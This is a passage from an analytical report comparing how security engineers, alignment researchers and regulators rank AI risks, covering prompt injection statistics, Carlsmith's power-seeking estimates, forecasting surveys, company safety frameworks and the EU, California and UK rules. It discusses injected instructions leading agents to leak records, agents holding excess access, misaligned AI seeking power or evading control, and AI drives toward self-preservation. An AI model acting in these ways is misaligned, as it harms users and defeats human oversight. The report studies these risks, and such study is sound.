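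Some other evidence fits OWASP's explanation poorly. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended form of prompt injection. If so, defences can't explain a shortage of incidents of this kind. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Companies may still limit the damage by restricting what a manipulated model can access, but that wouldn't necessarily make attacks rarer.

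Reporting bias is at least as plausible an explanation. A company may never discover that a hidden instruction caused a data leak, and if it does, it has reasons to keep quiet, whereas anyone who checks a chatbot's false statement can see the error. Classification can widen the gap, because prompt injection is a cause and several other entries describe effects. If an injected instruction makes an agent leak customer records, a classifier may file the incident under sensitive information disclosure rather than prompt injection.

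Such classifiers are also hard to check. For a separate project, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared a language model's classifications with those of human reviewers on ten incidents, at least one from each of seven risk categories. A sample of that size is useful for finding obvious problems but far too small to estimate an error rate for each category.

Better data could test whether defence is keeping the count low. If it is, similar companies with weaker protection should suffer more successful injections. If companies are underreporting incidents, the count should jump when they have to disclose them.

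New disclosure rules may help only in part. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that this duty isn't aimed at excessive agency. If an agent deletes the wrong files using permissions its owner gave it, the manufacturer may have no exploited flaw to report.

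Even if OWASP is right about defence, prompt injection may not be the best target for additional security spending. The vote may reflect how bad attacks would be without today's protections, while incidents reflect the attacks that still get through. A company needs to know how bad unprotected attacks would be when deciding whether to keep its defences, but to choose what to add, it needs to know how much each further measure would reduce the remaining loss.

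Incident counts also omit the size of each loss. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the software-security company Mend.io, reasonably suggests that practitioners may look for attackers and overlook ordinary errors. But it also describes failures without an attacker as the most expensive, which incident counts can't establish because they give a harmless wrong answer the same weight as a ruinous theft.

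OWASP's main recommendation to builders is to assume that someone will deceive the model and to limit the damage it can then do. Suppose a company expects four successful prompt injections a year, each exposing a database at a cost of $500,000. Restricting the agent to one record at a time might cut the cost of each injection to $5,000. The expected annual loss would then fall from $2 million to $20,000, even if all four injections still succeeded.

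Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, questions the emphasis on restriction. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses. If he is right, limiting agency reduces one risk but leaves other weaknesses unrepaired for longer, and a ranking that scores each flaw separately will not show that trade-off.

### Losses the owner doesn't pay

A company that ranks threats by annualised loss counts only its own losses. Like the losses in Allianz's survey, these can include lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so harm to customers counts, but only to the extent that customers can make the company pay for it.

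Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance each year of leaking a hospital's medical records, which would cost the hospital $1 million and its patients $20 million. The hospital's annualised loss is $100,000, so a $300,000 safeguard that prevents the leak for one year would cost the hospital more than it saves. Including the patients' losses raises the annualised loss to $2.1 million, seven times the cost of the safeguard.

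SSVC can correct some of this. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses a version that factors in effects on public well-being, so a flaw in a water system can get priority even if the utility would lose little money. But each organisation still judges its own system.

Judging systems one at a time also misses the risk that many companies will suffer losses at once because they depend on the same AI model or software. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million to an AI failure, each calculates an annualised loss of $100,000. If the failures are independent, about ten companies suffer one in a typical year, and their combined loss is $100 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, they lose nothing in most years but have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion in total.

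The combined expected loss is the same whether the companies' failures are independent or happen together. But the average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $190 million if they are independent and $10 billion if they happen together. Each company's ranking would also be the same in either case, so adding up the figures in those rankings would not reveal the shared danger.

In OWASP's examples, the corrupted open-source library scores 9.7, the same as the agent that keeps an administrator's access. The access problem affects the systems that one agent administers, whereas the library could affect every company that installs it. A regulator, an insurer or the library's maintainers would have good reason to rank the library first.

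### Attackers' AI and the budget year

Even a careful estimate of the owner's losses can be out of date before the budget year ends. In April 2026, an AI model became the first to take over a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

AI may also make attacks cheaper. If each attempt cost $200 and one in a hundred worked, attackers would profit on average as long as a break-in was worth more than $20,000 to them. Many small companies that weren't worth a skilled criminal's time could become worthwhile targets.

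Success against a weakly defended test network doesn't show how often real attacks will succeed, and defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. But an owner who sets priorities once a year assumes that attackers' abilities will stay much the same until the next budget, and that assumption is hard to rely on while AI is improving.

Faster attackers change some rankings more than others. CVSS scores may not change, since a successful attack does the same damage. EPSS scores can change as new attacks appear, but the model is trained on past exploitation. The AIVSS score for the agent flaw in the earlier example would rise from 7.3 to 9.4 as soon as someone made the theoretical attack work. OWASP sets the threat multiplier at 0.97 by default partly because AI can now quickly turn a description of a flaw into an attack.

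Annualised loss can be most misleading when a protection lasts longer than the budget year. A new access system, like the slow-to-build protection against Risk B, may not be worth its price at this year's level of risk, but could be well worth it if the risk keeps doubling.

OWASP recommends reassessing agents on a schedule, such as quarterly or annually, and whenever the agent or the threats against it change significantly. The release of a much more capable model should count as such a change. If a protection takes a year or more to install, engineers also have to estimate what attackers will be able to do by the time it is ready.

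## How alignment researchers rank routes to catastrophe

Alignment researchers concentrate on failures that nobody could repair or learn from afterwards, whereas a security engineer can usually do both after an attack. The usual reason, given by Grey and Segerie, is that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and then build better safeguards, so it has to prevent the first one.

Alignment researchers usually aim to lower the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. Under this objective, a wave of AI fraud that cost $1 trillion would matter only to the extent that it made such a catastrophe more likely.

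### Maxipok and the people now alive

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this objective into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit everyone impartially, and he restated and defended it in 2013. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he has also argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for anyone who adds up all welfare and is neutral about risk.

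The argument rests on the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in ten million would then save a billion lives in expectation, as many as would be saved by preventing a war that was certain to kill a billion people but leave humanity able to recover. Relying on such tiny probabilities is open to the fanaticism objection, though most alignment researchers think the real probabilities are much larger.

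Maxipok also ignores differences between OK outcomes. Suppose one policy raises the probability of an OK outcome from 90% to 91%, while another leaves it at 90% but makes every OK future 10% better. If an ordinary OK future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the expected values are 0.91 and 0.99. Someone following Maxipok would choose the first policy, although the second has the higher expected value.

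Alignment researchers can rank the same risks first without relying on the argument about future lives. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, argued in 2022 that a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within our lifetimes is reason enough to work on it. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than now die worldwide each year.

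The two arguments lead to different rankings in other cases. For someone who counts only people now alive, killing 99% of them is almost as bad as killing everyone, but Bostrom considers extinction far worse because the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could rebuild. A catastrophe in 2095 would kill few people who are alive today, so the date matters much more if future lives don't count. A permanent loss of human control that left everyone comfortable could rank alongside extinction under maxipok, but far below it for someone concerned with deaths.

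### Carlsmith's chain of premises

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate the probability of one from past cases. The best-known attempt to estimate it another way is an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe, in which misaligned AI systems seek power over humans, into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that every premise is true.

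Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares these figures with forecasts that the company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters, last updated in May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build powerful AI that plans and acts on its own | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
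| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

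The final products differ by a factor of about 25, but the products of the first four premises are close, at 14% and 10%. Someone ranking risks by the chance of a trillion-dollar loss would therefore get much the same answer from either column. Nearly all the disagreement is about the remaining premises, which cover whether people could stop the systems and whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the last question largely ethical, so he gives the superforecasters' answer less weight. If they had answered 95%, as he did, their product would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

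In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. Raising the two premises he had put at 40% to 56% each would be enough to exceed 10%. Shorter timelines alone would not, because the original chain would give only 7.9% even if powerful AI were certain to arrive before 2070.

### When multiplication misleads

For three premises, the rule behind the chain is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

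The rule is always true, but people can easily put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. In the hard case, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in the easy case 10%. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so a careless forecaster multiplies the three 50% chances together and gets 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard and the later steps are much more likely.

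Long chains can also understate a risk because people hesitate to give extreme probabilities. Someone who never assigns more than 80% to a step cannot get more than 26% from six steps, or 11% from ten. A chain also covers only one route. The alignment researcher Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and has objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, preferring to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

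Reversing the question changes which outcome looks improbable. If survival required five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 41%.

The same mistake about conditions can overstate a risk. Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns disempowerment, assumes that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, and governments would probably have responded by then. If the right probability of disempowerment given that response were 10%, a forecaster who ignored the response and put it at 40% would make the final figure four times too high. Leaving out a necessary step also overstates the risk.

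It is sensible to check the result by also estimating the whole probability directly. When the superforecasters did this, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Part of that gap arises because the product of a group's medians doesn't generally equal the median of its members' products. If a ranking depends on differences smaller than fivefold, the choice of method could determine the order.

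### The tournament and the newer surveys

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the largest set of direct estimates from people who had to defend them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. They worked first alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers also paid participants for predicting other participants' answers.

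Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives these medians for the period up to 2100:

| | AI: experts | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear weapons: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 4% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 25% | 18% | 2% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of catastrophe but AI as the most likely cause of extinction. They evidently thought that a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors and that an AI catastrophe might well leave none. Some teams argued that AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI system might need to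 succeed only once.

The gap between AI and nuclear weapons is even smaller in a ranking by expected deaths. AI would rank slightly higher if catastrophes short of extinction typically killed 10% of people, but nuclear weapons would rank higher if such catastrophes killed more than about 14%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other's views much, despite four months of discussion. The later adversarial collaboration ended in a similar deadlock.

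The experts were not a neutral sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

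In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among people used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about catastrophe but not extinction, using the same threshold of 10% of people dying within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. Even the higher figure is below the 12% from the tournament's experts in 2022, so four years of rapid progress have not obviously made experts more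 worried about this outcome. However, the panels had different members, and the tournament did not ask for separate forecasts for slow and fast progress.

The median expert also attributes a larger share of this century's total risk of global catastrophe to AI if AI progress is rapid (67%) than if it is slow (about 30%).

Surveys of AI researchers in general give less consistent results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey reports a median probability of 5% for outcomes like human extinction on three of four question wordings, and 10% on the other. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked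 more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting answers. Only 3% named existential risk.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The open question measures what comes to mind first, and the AI Impacts question measures how likely people think a named outcome is.

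Familiarity with the arguments may also affect how concerned experts are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look for them.

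### What the numbers can support

Forecasters can't check extinction estimates against past outcomes, the way a weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days given a 30% chance of rain. Waiting would hardly help. Nobody would be left to compare the estimates after an extinction, and humanity surviving AI until 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' figure, because survival is just 3% more likely on that figure than on the experts'.

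Short-range accuracy cannot replace such a record. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy so far with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI progress are evidence about how fast AI improves, but they are little evidence about whether people could stop a dangerous system.

The estimates are more useful for finding where people disagree, as in the comparison with Carlsmith. They also support a ranking when people with very different figures agree on it. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered diseases and 0.1% from nuclear war. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.01% from engineered diseases and 0.074% from nuclear war. Both put AI first, although they disagree about second place and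 Ord's definition of the harm is broader.

Some decisions are also the same across the whole range. Halving a 0.2% chance of extinction would prevent 8 million expected deaths, and halving a 10% chance would prevent 400 million. Either would justify a large research programme if the programme could halve the risk. The figures can't show whether it could, and they are far too rough to rank two routes whose probabilities differ by a factor of two.

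Participants in the tournament seem not to have set priorities by their risk estimates alone. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given low estimates of its risk. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the most in their final answers. They may have thought that AI was more neglected than nuclear weapons but not a larger problem.

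### Which risks the companies track

To test each new model, AI companies need a list of specific dangerous abilities rather than a probability of extinction. Chin finds that leading developers typically base these assessments on three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and a sudden loss of control. Chin adds gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk.

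OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has the most explicit rule for choosing. A risk has to pass five tests before the company tracks it. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy and government would fare unevenly:

| Test | What it requires | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the AI's abilities to severe harm | Could pass |
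| Measurable | A way to measure the relevant ability | Hard to pass, since no test of one model can detect it |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | May fail if nobody dies and incomes rise |
| Net new | An outcome that older tools could not achieve at that scale or cost | Unclear, since propaganda and automation are old |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot undo | Could pass in the end, but each step may look reversible |

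Taken together, the tests strongly favour sudden harms that one model could cause. OpenAI's tracked categories in that version were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. No single word in the tests rules out gradual harm, and the last test allows for it, because a harm that cannot be undone qualifies however slowly it arrives.

The other two companies' frameworks focused on similar risks in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misaligned systems that might evade control, and harmful manipulation. DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, so companies with similar products can evidently disagree about whether to track slow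 influence on beliefs.

None of these versions tracked power centralisation as a category, although the Delphi panel put its probability of catastrophe not far below that of dangerous capabilities. A practical reason is that a company can refuse to release a model that helps people make weapons, but withholding one model won't stop the rest of the economy from replacing workers with AI. The frameworks are therefore better read as lists of what a developer can test for and act on than as rankings of the worst risks. A slow harm to which every company contributes a little could be missing from all of them.

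### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some researchers who worry about existential catastrophe think the field is wrong about how one would happen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, an advanced AI system causes extinction or irreversible collapse through an abrupt event, such as a takeover. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption interact and weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

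*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow route to catastrophe in which people could permanently lose control without a dramatic shock or any AI system planning to take it. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI takes over this work, institutions can prosper while paying less attention to what people want. These effects reinforce each other, since firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

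Carlsmith's 5% doesn't include this slow loss of human influence, because his chain requires misaligned systems that seek power. The tournament's extinction figures don't include it either, unless it eventually kills nearly everyone. But under maxipok, the usual objective, a permanent and drastic loss of human potential counts whether it takes a day or fifty years, so that objective gives no reason to leave the slow route out.

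Whether the harms accumulate depends on how quickly society recovers. Suppose AI reduces citizens' influence over their government by 2% a year. If public pressure restores the loss each year, nothing accumulates. Without any recovery, half the influence is gone after about 34 years, though no single year looks alarming. If ten companies contribute equally, each causes a loss of only 0.2% a year, which no test of a single model would reveal.

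The most natural reply to warnings of catastrophe is that people will notice the problem and correct course. Some experts in the 2026 panel expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. This is more convincing for sudden harms than for slow ones, which may never produce an event that everyone recognises as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues would add that people would be losing influence over voters, courts and markets, which are the means of correcting course.

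Aligned AI would help, because people could ask their AI systems to protect their interests, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because firms would still compete. A firm whose owner insists on keeping human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both owners' AI systems obey them perfectly. Even with aligned AI, people would need to agree on common rules while governments still had reason to listen to them.

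The complaint that the slow route is too vague to rank is harder to answer, because nobody has a good account of when a loss of influence becomes permanent. But researchers don't have to choose between the slow route and the sudden one. One researcher who co-wrote the work on disempowerment told a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, that extinction was possibly more likely than not, and that it could come either quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually. A society that had already handed most of its decisions to AI would also find it harder to stop a system that sought power, so reducing gradual disempowerment could make sudden catastrophe less likely too.

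## How governance specialists rank harms to society

Slow harms that every company contributes to a little are a natural subject for governments, since no company can prevent them alone. Governments publish lists of the risks they face, but when they write rules for AI, they usually sort risks into tiers or set a threshold, without ranking the risks within each group.

Ranking a risk doesn't create a legal duty. A company has to know whether a rule applies before it sells a product, and a court has to be able to check the regulator's answer. A rank such as "fourteenth most serious" doesn't give either of them enough information. A risk's rank also drops whenever someone adds a worse risk to the list, which isn't a good reason to change a company's obligations.

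Tiers are also a good way to handle rights. If some ways of treating people are wrong no matter how profitable they are, a legislature can ban them without deciding how they compare with harms such as power cuts. Officials also have to answer to the people harmed. Someone denied benefits because of faulty software can reasonably ask why the law didn't cover that software, and it is a poor answer to say that their loss ranked 19th, particularly if the ranking used no distributional weights.

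Sorting risks into tiers also has drawbacks. Two nearly identical risks can land in different tiers, and a regulator with ten inspectors and hundreds of companies in the same tier still has to decide which to inspect first.

### Sorting by use: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that wants to know where its system belongs can work through four questions:

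1. Is the practice banned? The list includes scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.
2. If not, is the system a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or does it serve a sensitive purpose such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits or policing? Then it is usually "high-risk", and its provider must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
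3. Does it talk to people or generate realistic images, sound or text? Then people must be able to find out that they are dealing with AI.
4. If none of these applies, the Act adds almost no duties.

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but companies usually don't estimate either to determine a system's tier. Legislators made that judgement once for each category of use, so a credit-scoring system usually falls in the same tier whether or not it is accurate. Sorting systems by use also leaves gaps. For example, software that replaces workers may face no duties, even though software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The Act also excludes military systems.

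Thousands of companies may use one general-purpose model in different ways, so the Act has a separate category, "systemic risk", for the most capable models. The category covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold based on size rather than harm.

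"Society as a whole" could include a slow loss of human influence. But the EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists only four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar list.

The Act does not specify how many years of harm to count. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, so the horizon is in effect as long as the product stays in use. The Act does not make clear whether to count damage that outlasts the product, such as inequality that persists for a generation.

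### Sorting by deaths and dollars: California's SB 53

Californian legislators started from the size of the harm. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and the developer's model would contribute materially to the harm.
- The harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.
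- It arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes the law look broader than it is by listing the casualties and the three kinds of behaviour as alternatives, when the statute requires both.

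The law's objective is close to an exceedance probability, the chance that harm passes a set threshold. The law counts one incident that kills 51 people but not a hundred incidents that kill 40 each, 4,000 deaths in total. It ranks AI help with biological weapons high and leaves out discrimination. It also seems to leave out a $2 billion theft in which a gang closely directs an AI model, because a human supervised the crime.

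SB 53 doesn't state a time horizon either. Companies must review their safety frameworks every year and report critical incidents within 15 days, but those deadlines don't set how far ahead companies must look for risks. Its phrase "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify a period or a probability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe probable, though they might well call it material.

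The threshold was a political choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set it at 100 people, and legislators had lowered it to 50 by September 2025. Both numbers are far smaller than the Delphi panel's 1 million deaths or the forecasting tournaments' 800 million.

California's AI safety law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, so it excludes smaller models no matter how much harm they do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. The legislature accepted that smaller developers' models may become dangerous later, and told the state's technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definition.

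### Planning for emergencies: the UK register

The UK's National Risk Register comes closer to a ranking. It covers 95 risks, from floods to nuclear accidents abroad, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method:

1. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.
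2. They estimate the chance of that scenario within five years, or within two years if the risk is malicious, because such threats change faster. They score it from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%).
3. They score its impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment.
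4. They plot the two scores on a risk matrix, with the usual weaknesses of such grids.

Outside experts also challenge the assessments. A future pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which makes it one of the most serious risks on the list.

Using two time horizons can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose an AI system that runs a water network has a 2.5% chance each year of cutting off the supply by mistake, and attackers have the same chance of making it do so. Officials assess the accident over five years, which gives it an 11.9% chance and a likelihood score of 4. They assess the attack over two years, which gives it a 4.9% chance and a score of 3. The accident ranks higher only because officials assess it over a longer period.

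The register's objective is preparation, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes it as a planning tool, not a prediction. AI therefore appears mostly as something that worsens other emergencies. Cyberattacks are among the most significant risks, and according to the guide, AI can make them faster and easier to launch. The seven risks officials added in July 2026 include cyberattacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems, as well as interference in democracy.

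AI has no score in the matrix. The government treats it as a chronic risk, which erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years, and assesses it in a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament as a Cabinet Office minister that the science and technology department keeps scenarios of losing control over AI in another register. The public matrix therefore can't show whether the government considers loss of control more or less serious than a flood.

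"Chronic" describes a slow loss of influence better than a sudden failure. In October 2026, the government warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the incidents it is designed to handle. That sounds like an acute risk, which the register defines as a discrete event that needs a sudden emergency response.

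The three invented risks from earlier show how differently the designs treat the same harms:

| Risk | EU AI Act | SB 53 | UK register |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine security incidents, $10 billion a year | No tier of their own | Don't count unless one incident passes the threshold | Scored only if a single attack is a national emergency |
| B: catastrophe, 1 in 10,000 a year | Systemic risk, if a general-purpose model causes it | Counts, if one incident includes a listed behaviour | Impact 5, likelihood 1, or excluded as too extreme |
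| C: wrongly refused credit or benefits, $4 billion a year | High-risk | Doesn't count | Outside the matrix |

### How politics changes the order of action

A tier sets what companies must do, and governments also decide when they must do it. The EU changed those dates in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, about four months after the amendment, as the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

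The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. If the duties would have prevented half of a loss like Risk C, the 16-month delay for sensitive uses would cost its victims about $2.7 billion.

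This order doesn't follow from the Act's definition of risk. Fake nudes have identifiable victims, few people defend them, and a ban on them is fairly simple to write. The high-risk duties apply to many ordinary businesses, and the Commission argued that the technical standards those businesses would need weren't ready. The dates are therefore better evidence of what legislators could agree on quickly than of which harm they consider worse.

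*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals by members of the US Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. The sponsors evidently see the main danger in a few very capable models, whereas most of the EU's tiers concern the uses of ordinary ones.

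The proposals differ over when that danger arises. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This makes most sense if the harm begins with public access, since it would do less about a model used only inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These measures fit a fear of losing control of a model, possibly before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it relies more on finding dangerous models case by case.

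Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it this month, they would not begin until mid-2028, which is probably too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right.

### Does catastrophe displace present injustice?

The EU left its duties on systemic risk in place, while people refused loans by an algorithm have to wait for protection. This fits a complaint AI ethics researchers have made for years, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the Distraction Argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

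The argument is that limited talent, funding and attention go to unlikely disasters while AI already harms people, especially those in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. Rankings by expected loss are particularly open to this criticism because of the Pascal's mugging problem.

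The complaint has spread well beyond academic ethics. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that talk of doom serves technology companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that speakers who use it draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. On her view, "AI risk" is a bad entry for any list of risks, because a welfare benefits algorithm and a protein-folding tool share little besides the label.

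Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that it doesn't compete with work on present harms for a fixed budget. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* recommends assuming that claims that one concern distracts from the other are false unless someone shows otherwise. Suppose funders spend $10 million a year on present harms, and a new donor who cares only about extinction adds $5 million. The share for present harms falls from 100% to 67%, but the amount stays at $10 million. If the $5 million came out of the original $10 million, the critics would be right. Some measures, such as outside testing and incident reporting, can also help with both concerns.

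*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second had 3,000 split equally between the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

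Study 1 asked how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Study 2 asked how likely they are within ten years and how large their impact would be. Study 3 asked about all three. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, their ratings of immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, should fall. These are the effects of the existential headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
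|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
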